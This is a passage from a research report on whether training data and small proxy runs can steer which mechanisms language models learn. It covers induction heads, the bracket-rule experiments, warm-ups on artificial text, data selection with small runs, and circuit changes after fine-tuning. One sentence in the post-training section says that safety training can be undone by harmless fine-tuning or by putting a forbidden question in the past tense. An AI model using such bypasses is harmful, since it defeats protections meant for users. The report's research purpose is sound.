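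Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. To reduce this, Wang and Murfet calculated them for only 4,000 steps' worth of text and trained on that text repeatedly. Someone who already knows how induction heads work could have found the repeated sequences here with a simple search. The method would be more useful for mechanisms whose supporting data nobody can guess.

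### Moving networks between the bracket rules

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to control as defined in this report, because it concerns which of two mechanisms a network learns. In the bracket task, the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The Nested rule also requires that, reading left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The training data fit both rules equally well.

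Wang and Murfet used only strings that both rules classify the same way, rather than breaking the tie with strings that the rules classify differently. They aimed to make one rule less likely by raising its local learning coefficient, λ (a higher value means a more complex solution).

Wang and Murfet took three networks that were close to Nested and three that were close to Equal-Count, and measured how 1,024 training strings affected λ in each. The strings that raised λ most for Nested, compared with Equal-Count, tended to be what they called "almost nested", meaning correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `()))`. Among the strings with the opposite effect, they focused on "almost equal" ones like `))(())`, in which the two counts differ by two and the running total is mostly below zero. Both rules reject all of these strings.

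The original training set had 200,000 strings, half of them valid. For one new dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the invalid strings with almost nested ones. For another, they removed 67,100 invalid strings and added about 76,000 almost equal ones. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings that only Nested rejects.

| Training data | Average share of test strings rejected |
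|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| Extra almost equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training data included extra almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This is the clearest demonstration in any of the four studies that data can determine the mechanism, since the same starting weights and data orders had previously produced a mixture of rules. With extra almost equal strings, more networks learned Nested, but not all of them did. A single run would therefore have been enough for a developer who wanted Equal-Count, but not for one who wanted Nested. Control in the strict sense requires a dataset that reliably produces each rule, and Wang and Murfet found one only for Equal-Count.

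They think the difference arose because almost nested strings were rarer to begin with. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal. The first dataset therefore increased its chosen type roughly 70-fold and the second roughly 20-fold.

One of the predictions about λ also failed. Adding almost nested strings raised λ for Nested and hardly changed it for Equal-Count, as predicted. Adding almost equal strings was expected to raise λ for Equal-Count, but it lowered λ for both rules, and by more for Nested. This still made Nested simpler relative to Equal-Count, so the networks moved in the intended direction, but not for the reason given in advance. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which is exact only for tiny changes, may not hold when a third of the dataset changes.

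This failure matters for anyone who would use the equation on a run they can't repeat. Wang and Murfet could check the outcome by training another 100 networks. They had no comparison dataset that repeated randomly chosen strings to the same extent, so some of the effect could come from repetition itself. But repetition alone would not easily explain why the two datasets moved the networks in opposite directions.

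### Removing the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress induction heads in a much larger model, with 1 billion parameters. Their training method, HAPAX, uses ordinary text but leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, training doesn't reward the model for predicting the second "Dursley".

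Two models were trained with Pythia's settings on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one with HAPAX and one normally. HAPAX masked 31.7% of the tokens, which gives an idea of how much ordinary text rewards copying.

To test copying, the team gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated them without the last one, and checked whether the model predicted the missing token. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of the tokens in total and reduced accuracy by 89%.

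Masking almost a third of the tokens might have damaged copying because the model had less to learn from. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked in each context, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The damage therefore came from which tokens were masked rather than how many. The control run stopped at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, but the ordinary model had already learned to copy by then.

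In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps. This comparison understates the change, because six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model attended to the right place but made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

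Suppressing copying did much less damage to in-context learning that doesn't depend on copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this with 34 tasks in which the model sees five examples and has to complete a new one. For instance, it should produce "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When they chose examples that never contained the right answer, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

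The safer conclusion from that reversal is that this kind of in-context learning survived, not that HAPAX improves it. In a task with two possible labels, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, excluding the right answer means that all five examples show the wrong one, so a model that tends to copy will do badly. When the team excluded the answer, the ordinary model's accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Both models were weak, however, with averages near 20%, so it is unclear whether a more capable model would manage as well without copying.

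These results come mainly from one seed. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two more seeds, with different numerical precision and hardware, and when they compared a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The effect on copying is too large to attribute to the seed. Differences of a few points on individual tasks could easily be chance, given how much test scores vary between runs of the same recipe.

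The team also tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the attention pattern typical of these heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Models kept learning other ways to copy as long as the data rewarded copying.

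### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach and added data designed to exercise induction heads. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes artificial snippets into ordinary text. Each snippet contains 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of adding a snippet before each natural example fell steadily from 50% to zero over the run, so there was about one snippet for every four natural examples overall. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order, or chose between the two orders at random.

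They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds for each version. All models of the same size had the same compute budget, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller models, the snippets had roughly the intended effect. Induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous. At 1 billion parameters the pattern reversed. The model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with some induction activity, while the best of the snippet-trained versions had 6. Sabry and Belz say their method reliably increases induction activity, but their results support this only for the smaller models.

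The extra activity brought no consistent benefit. Scores on standard tests were nearly the same with and without snippets. On a set of simple in-context tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-only model was clearly the best at 1 billion parameters. The snippets also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, although the effect shrank with model size. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 21.8 to about 26 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

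Sabry and Belz then tested whether performance on the simple in-context tasks depended on the induction heads by switching off the strongest one in each layer. The table shows the change in each model's score, with the change from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in brackets.

| Parameters | Natural text only | With forward-copying snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
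| 0.5 billion | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1 billion | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

The natural-only models depended more on their strongest induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make behaviour depend on it, and that researchers should test both. This is good advice, but the results are noisy. Switching off random heads in the smallest natural-only model raised its score by 17%, which is nearly as large as the effect being studied.

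The smaller drops also have two possible explanations. The snippet-trained models may have relied less on copying, or they may have had spare induction heads that took over. Removing one head per layer leaves any others in that layer in place, so this test can't distinguish between these explanations. Sabry and Belz favour redundancy, which would mean the mechanism still matters even though no single head does. Switching off all the induction heads together would be a better way to tell.

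Adding examples of a behaviour to the training data also may not produce the mechanism a developer intends. Sabry and Belz looked for "anti-induction" heads, which would copy text backwards, but the scores stayed near zero even in models trained on reversed snippets. Those models might have learned to reverse text with a different attention pattern, which the score would miss.

### Why some interventions delay and others prevent

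The four studies differ in how much of the reward for copying they changed, and for how long.

| Study | Change to the training data | Duration | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Deleted or repeated up to 10% of sequences | Early stretch only | Formed later or sooner, with comparable final scores |
| Wang and Murfet | Removed repeated sequences from the loss, or gave them more weight | Whole run of about 20,000 steps | Almost absent, or earlier and stronger |
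| Şahin and colleagues | Removed every repeated pair of tokens from the loss | Whole run of 19,900 steps | Far fewer and weaker |
| Sabry and Belz | Added copying snippets to natural text | Whole run, fading to zero | Slightly more in small models, fewer at 1 billion parameters |

A rough model in which practice at copying accumulates steadily explains most of this. Suppose induction heads form after T tokens of ordinary text, once the network has had enough of this practice. If a developer cuts the practice per token by a fraction r, the heads form after T/(1 − r) tokens instead, so cutting it by half doubles the number of tokens needed. To prevent the heads from forming during a run of R tokens, r has to be greater than 1 − T/R.

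In Chen and colleagues' smallest model, the heads had formed by about step 2,000. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps, so a developer would have to remove more than 98.6% of the training signal for the heads to prevent them from forming before the end. In Olmo 3's 5.5-trillion-token pretraining, the figure would be 99.9% if the heads formed after 5 billion tokens. Briefly deleting sequences that carry about half of the influence should therefore only delay the heads. Masking nearly all the repetition throughout a 20,000-step run could plausibly prevent them from forming.

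On this account, an intervention that prevents a mechanism in a short run might only delay it in a long one. Şahin and colleagues' results offer slight evidence of this. If the ordinary model's copying accuracy stayed near 94%, the HAPAX model's must have risen from 13% at step 5,000 to about 30% by the end of training. The HAPAX model could have learned to copy from similar tokens, which HAPAX did not mask.

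But the rough model leaves out another difference between masking and deletion. When HAPAX masks the second "Dursley" after "Mrs", it removes a case in which copying would have been right. If the next "Mrs" comes before "Potter", that token still counts toward the loss, and a model that copies "Dursley" is penalized. Among the tokens that count, copying an earlier pair is therefore always wrong. The training discourages copying rather than just not rewarding it, which would explain why so many of the HAPAX model's heads suppressed the repeated token. It also fits the finding that the model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Deleting whole documents can't have this effect, because it removes the cases where copying works along with the cases where it fails.

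The random-masking control supports the same explanation. Masking random tokens gives the model fewer examples of copying but leaves copying's share of the remaining training unchanged, and copying still developed normally. Chen and colleagues similarly found that induction scores kept rising when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences in part of the training. Whether copying helps prediction on the remaining data seems to matter more than how many examples of it the model sees.

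This also explains why the bracket experiment could change the mechanism without removing any reward. Neither rule had an advantage on the training data, so a small intervention could determine which one the model learned. But no other mechanism predicts repeated text as well as induction heads do, so a developer who wants to prevent them from forming has to counteract the loss for the whole run.

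### Two meanings of in-context learning

Chen and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, while Şahin and colleagues found that in-context learning survived with far fewer induction heads. Both can be right because the two groups measured different abilities.

Chen and colleagues compared the loss late in a text with the loss near its start, which is nearly the same measure Olsson and colleagues used. When they deleted repetitive sequences from the training data, the induction heads weakened and this measure got worse. When they repeated those sequences, both improved.

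Şahin and colleagues show that this measure mostly captures copying. Later tokens in a text have more earlier text to copy from, and nearly a third of all tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier. On ordinary text, the measure improved suddenly in the normally trained model and worsened over training in the HAPAX model. When the team considered only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normally trained model.

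Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that repetitive data affect copying, and that copying helps a model predict the later parts of a text. Their experiment doesn't completely isolate the heads because, as they acknowledge, repetitive data might improve the measure by some other route. It provides little evidence about whether a model can infer from examples that it should name a capital city. HAPAX provides better evidence on that question and suggests that induction heads are not necessary for this kind of inference. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that such tasks depend mainly on function-vector heads. Those heads also developed in the HAPAX model, so they do not seem to need a strong induction stage first.

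Sabry and Belz's removal tests fall between the two. Copying can solve some of their in-context tasks, such as choosing the first item in a list, but not others, such as giving the length of a word. A drop in the average score could therefore come entirely from the tasks that copying helps with.

### What a small change to a frontier mixture could do

A frontier developer can usually change only a small share of the training data without hurting the model's general performance. If a mechanism helps predict ordinary text as widely as copying does, the developer should expect a result like Chen and colleagues'. The 100,000 sequences they deleted were about 10% of the stretch of training they studied but only 0.07% of a full Pythia run. A change of that size might affect when the mechanism appears, but the finished model would probably have it anyway.

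Masking is not limited to a small share of the data, and a program can easily find repeated pairs, but this masking makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 with random masking. Its perplexity was therefore roughly three times as high, which no developer of a commercial model would accept. Some worsening is unavoidable, because preventing a mechanism removes any improvement in prediction that only that mechanism provides.

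A developer has more freedom to choose between two mechanisms when they fit the data equally well, because the choice need not raise the loss. The bracket experiment is the most relevant precedent, but it required a large change to the data, from about 0.5% of the invalid strings being almost nested to more than a third. Wang and Murfet also needed networks that had already learned each rule, and a test to distinguish them. A frontier developer might find both kinds of network among small proxy models, but would then have to assume that the same data favour the same mechanism at full size. Chen and colleagues' synthetic text did carry over from 14 million to 160 million parameters, though only for speeding up induction heads. They also computed influences in models of up to 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain any above 160 million, so they have no evidence that acting on those estimates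 would work above that size.

A small share of the training mixture can be a large share of the data relevant to one mechanism. A developer might want a model to add by carrying instead of recalling sums. If sums make up 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token mixture, they account for a billion tokens, and a developer able to alter 0.1% of the mixture could replace them all and add nine billion more. Copying is an unusually hard target because it helps predict almost a third of all tokens. None of the four studies tried changing nearly all the data relevant to a narrow mechanism in a language model, so it remains unknown whether such a mechanism would respond like the bracket rules or whether the other 99.9% of the text would affect the outcome.

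## Direct tests of whether small-scale findings survive scaling up

The interventions on induction heads used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers can test whether small-scale findings extrapolate by repeating the experiments with bigger models and more data, but few have done this for a claim about mechanisms. The most thorough attempt concerns a short warm-up on artificial text.

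### A warm-up on brackets

In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before training on ordinary text. The standard choice is a language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in `( [ ( ] ) )`. In 2025 Hu and colleagues reported that pre-pretraining let models learn English from less text and improved their judgements of grammar. They attributed these gains to a grammatical prior, meaning that training on brackets had prepared the models for the nested structure of sentences. The models in this line of work had at most 1 billion parameters, and most were trained on under 2 billion tokens of ordinary text.

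Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using 21 billion tokens. The warm-up took 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. Each model then trained on one of four mixtures: C4 (cleaned web text) or the first-stage mixtures of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Marin. They scored the models on ten tests of reading, science, common sense and word prediction, and averaged the scores over the second half of training.

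Any extra training might help a model, so the team also ran a control warm-up of the same length on ordinary text from the mixture. The table shows the average change in test scores across the four mixtures, compared with no warm-up.

| Parameters | Bracket warm-up | Ordinary-text warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 1 billion | +1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 3 billion | +1.3 points | +0.2 points |

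The warm-up's benefit did not shrink with longer training, which suggests that it was more than a temporary head start. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, the gain was 1.2 points on C4 and 1.1 on Marin after 21 billion tokens, and 1.6 and 1.2 after 100 billion. On Marin, the model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so a warm-up of 1 billion tokens saved at least 21 billion tokens of training.

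Most of these comparisons used one run each. For the 3-billion-parameter model on Marin, however, the team trained three seeds with the bracket warm-up and three without, on 21 billion tokens. The gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, and the scores without the warm-up varied by only 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence at 7 billion parameters is weaker because all four measurements came from the same pair of runs, and their average gain of 0.6 points is barely more than the variation between seeds at 3 billion.

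The gain disappeared in two cases. On the Olmo 3 mixture, it was −0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and zero at 3 billion. On the Marin mixture, it fell from 1.9 points to 0.2 when the team removed all web text, leaving only code and mathematics. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% while keeping most of the web text left the gain at 2.0 points, so the large share of mathematics did not cause the drop.

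Yamaguchi's team could not explain the Olmo 3 result. Those runs may have been flawed, because larger models barely outperformed smaller ones even without a warm-up. The team's task scores on the Olmo 3 mixture averaged about 42.5 at 500 million parameters and 42.8 at 3 billion, while the average on Marin rose from 47 to 54. But if the runs were sound, a developer using a mixture like Olmo 3's would have gained nothing from a method that worked on three other mixtures.

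### The benefit survived, but its explanation did not

If the warm-up gave models a grammatical prior, it should improve their scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. With the bracket warm-up, the average BLiMP score rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, but only one of those gains was larger than its variation between checkpoints. On the ten general tests, the gain was larger than that variation in 10 of the 12 combinations. On C4 at 500 million parameters, the combination closest to the original experiments, the BLiMP score fell by 0.6 points.

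Scores on this test also vary a lot within a single run. On the SmolLM3 mixture at 500 million parameters, the model with the warm-up scored 2.9 points higher than the one without it at the final checkpoint, but 0.3 points lower on average over the second half of training. In half of the 12 combinations, the warm-up appeared to help by one of these measures but not the other. Researchers who tested only the last checkpoint could easily have found support for the grammatical prior by luck.

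Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the warm-up teaches long-range retrieval instead, since a model has to look back to the matching opening bracket to close a pair. They gave the models texts in which a list of nouns appears twice. The bracket warm-up reduced the prediction error on these texts in all 12 combinations, and in 7 the reduction was larger than the variation between checkpoints.

Other warm-ups support this account. One used successive states of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The states have no grammar, but the model must look back at the same part of the grid in the previous state. This warm-up raised the general scores by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters, almost as much as brackets did. Another, removing duplicates from a list, requires knowing whether a number has appeared but not where, and it lowered scores by 7.2 points.

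Retrieval explains the results better than grammar does, but the evidence has gaps:

- The team averaged the error over the whole text, including the first copy of the list, so a model that was simply better at predicting text would also have improved.
- In the three-seed check, retrieval got slightly worse in one seed, which still gained 1.9 points on the general tests.
- On the Olmo 3 mixture at 3 billion parameters, retrieval improved but the general scores did not. The ordinary-text warm-up improved retrieval there by twice as much as brackets did.

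The team also inferred retrieval from test scores, without identifying any attention heads that perform it. The earlier argument for the grammatical prior relied on the same kind of evidence.

These results do not show that the mechanism changed with scale. The grammatical explanation already failed at 500 million parameters, which is within the range of the earlier studies, so more careful measurement may have overturned it. The new runs were also much longer, and a real grammatical advantage could have faded after the first 2 billion tokens. In either case, the small studies correctly predicted that the warm-up would help larger models, but their account of what the models had learned did not hold up.

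### Lasting traces and misleading failures

A related experiment tested how long a warm-up's effects last inside a network. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) warmed up a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical proofs, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The web text amounts to nearly 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 in the pretraining of the largest Olmo 3 model, so the run was long for the model's size.

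On the BLiMP grammar test, models with and without a warm-up reached about 80% within 25 billion tokens and stayed close together, as expected if any grammatical head start fades. But when Cheng and colleagues compared how the models' layers arranged the same inputs, the middle layers of the logic-trained model still differed from those of the ordinary model at the end of training. Warm-ups on brackets and on simple list operations left smaller differences. An early change in data can therefore cause internal differences that persist through forty times as much ordinary text and that a standard grammar test does not detect.

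The logic-trained model also did better on 17 simple language tasks, averaging 87.4% against 77.3% for the ordinary model. However, the team kept only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up had scored 80% or more, which favours models with warm-ups. Different representations also needn't mean different mechanisms.

A scale-up test can also fail to detect a real effect. Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks to study Canon layers, an addition to the architecture that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. In small models, these layers at least doubled the number of links a model could follow in a chain. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, some of the expected advantages appeared, but others could not be distinguished from noise, and every model failed at chains of just two links. In preliminary runs that trained models with 1 to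 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the advantage over ordinary transformers became clear.

Someone who stopped at the middle size might have concluded that the finding from the artificial tasks did not transfer. The result is one of the more encouraging ones for small experiments, but it concerns how an architecture affects performance, not how data affect a mechanism.

### From 14 million to 160 million parameters

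Only one of these scale-up tests used data designed to strengthen a known mechanism: Chen and colleagues' test of generated text for strengthening induction heads, described in the previous section. Text derived from a 14-million-parameter model raised the induction score of their 160-million-parameter model by 9.8%, while text derived from the larger model itself raised it by 2.6%. They conclude that the data needed to build induction heads are "scale-invariant", and that developers can use small models to design training data for larger ones.

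The result suggests that some useful information transfers, but the comparison doesn't fit the conclusion very well. If both models needed the same data, text derived from either should have worked about equally well. The text from one model worked nearly four times as well as the text from the other, so something besides model size probably mattered, such as which patterns the language model happened to extract. There was also only one such comparison.

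The best kind of data also depended on how much was added. In the 14-million-parameter model, generated text worked better than real influential sequences when the team added up to 50,000 sequences, but worse when they added 100,000. Chen's team suggest that the generated text ran out of variety. A developer who chose generated text after a small trial would have picked the worse option for 100,000 sequences, even with the same model.

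The range of sizes is also very small. The larger model has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and both belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same corpus. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model is 200 times larger than the larger Pythia model. Induction heads are an easy case for testing whether findings transfer across scales, because they form in models of every size with more than one layer. When networks could learn another mechanism almost as easily, which one they learn might be much more sensitive to scale.

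### Choosing training data with small runs

Developers have far more experience using small runs to predict which dataset will produce the best large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often these predictions are correct. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The corpora differed in their sources and in how strictly they had been filtered and deduplicated.

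For each pair of corpora, the team checked whether the small models correctly predicted which one would give better results at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs they got right:

decision accuracy = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

The 25 corpora form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, and random guessing would order about 150 of them correctly. Results from models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80% of the pairs, or roughly 240. Training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. Each small run therefore used about 0.15² ≈ 2% as much computation as a run at 1 billion parameters.

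Some abilities were much easier to predict than others. Small models could rank the corpora for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less computation than a full run. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Small models often do little better than guessing on a test, so their scores carry little information about their training data. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several tests by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of whether the model chose it. Using this measure and only 0.01% of the computation, they exceeded 80% decision accuracy on five well-known tests, including two of programming. They also tried eight ways of fitting a trend across several model sizes, but none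 gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the corpora at a single size.

Decision accuracy can be high even when small models pick a bad corpus. Suppose they rank the worst of the 25 corpora first and put the other 24 in the right order. They get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 92%, but a developer who follows the ranking trains on the worst corpus. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, makes this argument about agreement scores in general and calculates how large a loss each score allows. These are worst cases, and in practice small models are probably more likely to confuse corpora of similar quality, which does little harm.

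These results are the best reason to think that small experiments can guide decisions about data for large models. But going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than a sevenfold increase, whereas the Olmo 3 team relied on a thousandfold increase.

### How tuning changes the answer

Magnusson's team used a standard rule to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for each model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers instead tune a large model's settings to the chosen dataset, so small runs should be used to predict which dataset will be best after tuning.

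In one study, a slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two training datasets, DCLM, which is a large filtered web corpus, and a version of it with more duplicates removed. A model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on DCLM at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but did better with the other version at the slightly higher rate.

The reason is that the effect of one training step on the loss has two main parts. For a learning rate η, the change in loss on the test data is approximately

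change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²

where a measures how well the step agrees with what the test data reward, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss works against it. Suppose a = 4 and b = 30 for dataset A, while a = 3 and b = 10 for dataset B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.037 and B by 0.029, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.1 and B by 0.2, so the order reverses.

To fix this, the team proposes training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first part dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets and compared the rankings with those from larger, individually tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and, for all three small models, above 0.92 at the low rates.

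This substantially improves data selection, but it might make the small models less useful for studying mechanisms. A model trained for the usual time at such a low learning rate may not learn enough to form the mechanisms of interest. The proof that the method works is also for random-feature models, whose internal features never change during training. A small run can therefore rank datasets correctly without containing anything like the mechanism a large model will learn.

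Tuning also determines whether small runs can forecast loss. The usual formula, known as a scaling law, predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on T tokens as

L(N, T) = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

where researchers fit the constants to smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this formula holds even for models with 4 million parameters, contrary to earlier reports, but only after a thorough search for good settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no reliable pattern. With 256, they could forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters accurately.

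Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. In a random search, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some apparent differences between small and large models may therefore reflect how well researchers tuned them, and studies of mechanisms rarely include such a search. Forecasts also became unreliable when extrapolated further, because small errors in the fit grew and different samples of small runs gave very different estimates of E.

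### Why loss is easier to predict than a mechanism

Developers usually care about what a model can do, which is harder to forecast from small runs than loss is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how task performance changes as loss falls. They found a close fit to the expected linear trend (after a standard transformation) in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves, according to the survey of earlier work in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

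Ranking datasets is easier than predicting their scores, because the predictions can be wrong for every dataset and still put them in the right order. That may be why proxy runs remain useful when scaling laws fail to predict task performance.

The link between loss and ability also depends on keeping the data fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differ. They warn that this fails when the data change, and they limit their method to improving models on fixed data. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss on generic text is a poor guide when a developer compares corpora. A developer who wants to control a mechanism has to change the data, and can then no longer assume that equal loss means similar ability, the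 assumption that makes small-scale forecasts of loss most useful.

Mechanisms are even harder to predict. Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so many unpredictable details cancel out. Suppose a model could learn 10,000 separate skills, each of which lowers the loss by 0.0001 nats, and each training run has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. On average, the skills lower the loss by 0.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √(10,000 × 0.25) = 0.005. We could therefore predict the total reduction to about 1%, but our guess about whether the next run will learn a particular skill would have only a 50% chance of being right.

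Two mechanisms can also produce the same loss, as the two bracket rules did on their training strings. Loss changes gradually with size, but one mechanism can replace another over a narrow range of sizes, as happened when the sorting networks became wider.

Even so, it might be possible to predict how likely a mechanism is to appear without being able to predict whether it will appear in a particular run. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, once some networks could add longer numbers, the share that could do so grew gradually with size. If the share of networks with a given mechanism grew in a similar way, a developer could estimate it from seed sweeps at several sizes and extrapolate to a larger model. None of the proxy-run studies tried this, because they measured loss and test scores. It would also require a reliable way to identify the mechanism at every size, which is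 much harder than measuring loss.

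## What post-training and frontier runs show

Developers mostly use proxy runs to forecast how a model will perform at the end of pretraining. But using pretraining data to select a mechanism achieves little if post-training then replaces that mechanism.

### What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what pretraining has built. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a 7-billion-parameter Llama model keeps track of which object is in which box. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic was much better at this task but used largely the same circuit. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities. The wrapper can hide a capability, but a little more training on a relevant task brings it back.

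Safety training often seems to be a wrapper of this kind. Biderman and colleagues point out that it can fail when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data or just asks a forbidden question in the past tense.

Fine-tuning may change more when the pretrained model is bad at the task. In 2025 Xu Wang and colleagues studied mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved performance. The models' circuits for these tasks kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed considerably.

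*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines a more drastic kind of post-training, which turns an ordinary language model into a diffusion model. An ordinary model writes from left to right and sees only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap. Kong and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, with the diffusion models that other teams had made from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA.

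A model can do two of their four tasks from left to right, namely completing a sentence with the right name and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. The other two depend on the whole sequence. One is filling in a missing passage, and the other is Countdown, which asks for a sum that reaches a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 for 22. For each model and task, the team estimated how much every connection affected the answer and kept the top 1,000. They measured the overlap between two models' lists as

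overlap = connections on both lists / connections on at least one list

If the lists share s connections, the overlap is s/(2,000 − s), so the reported overlap of 0.193 for Qwen and Dream on the names task means their lists shared about 324. The table gives the other overlaps in the same form. It also gives the average layer where the computation took place, weighted by each layer's estimated effect on the answer.

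| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing passage | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On the two whole-sequence tasks, the computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier. On the names task, it moved slightly later and still depended on much of the old circuit. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4%.

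Kong and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the inherited computation where it suits the task and reorganises it elsewhere. The layer figures support this better than the connection counts do. The Qwen pair shared more connections on the missing passage than on names, and the Llama pair shared few on any task. The same mechanism can also use different connections, as the copying circuits in Pythia showed. The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text at once, so it is unclear which of these moved the computation.

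Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning keep the left-to-right design, so they probably disturb existing circuits less than this conversion did. The effect of long reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because it can reward problem-solving methods that are rare in pretraining text.

### Knowledge that pretraining left out

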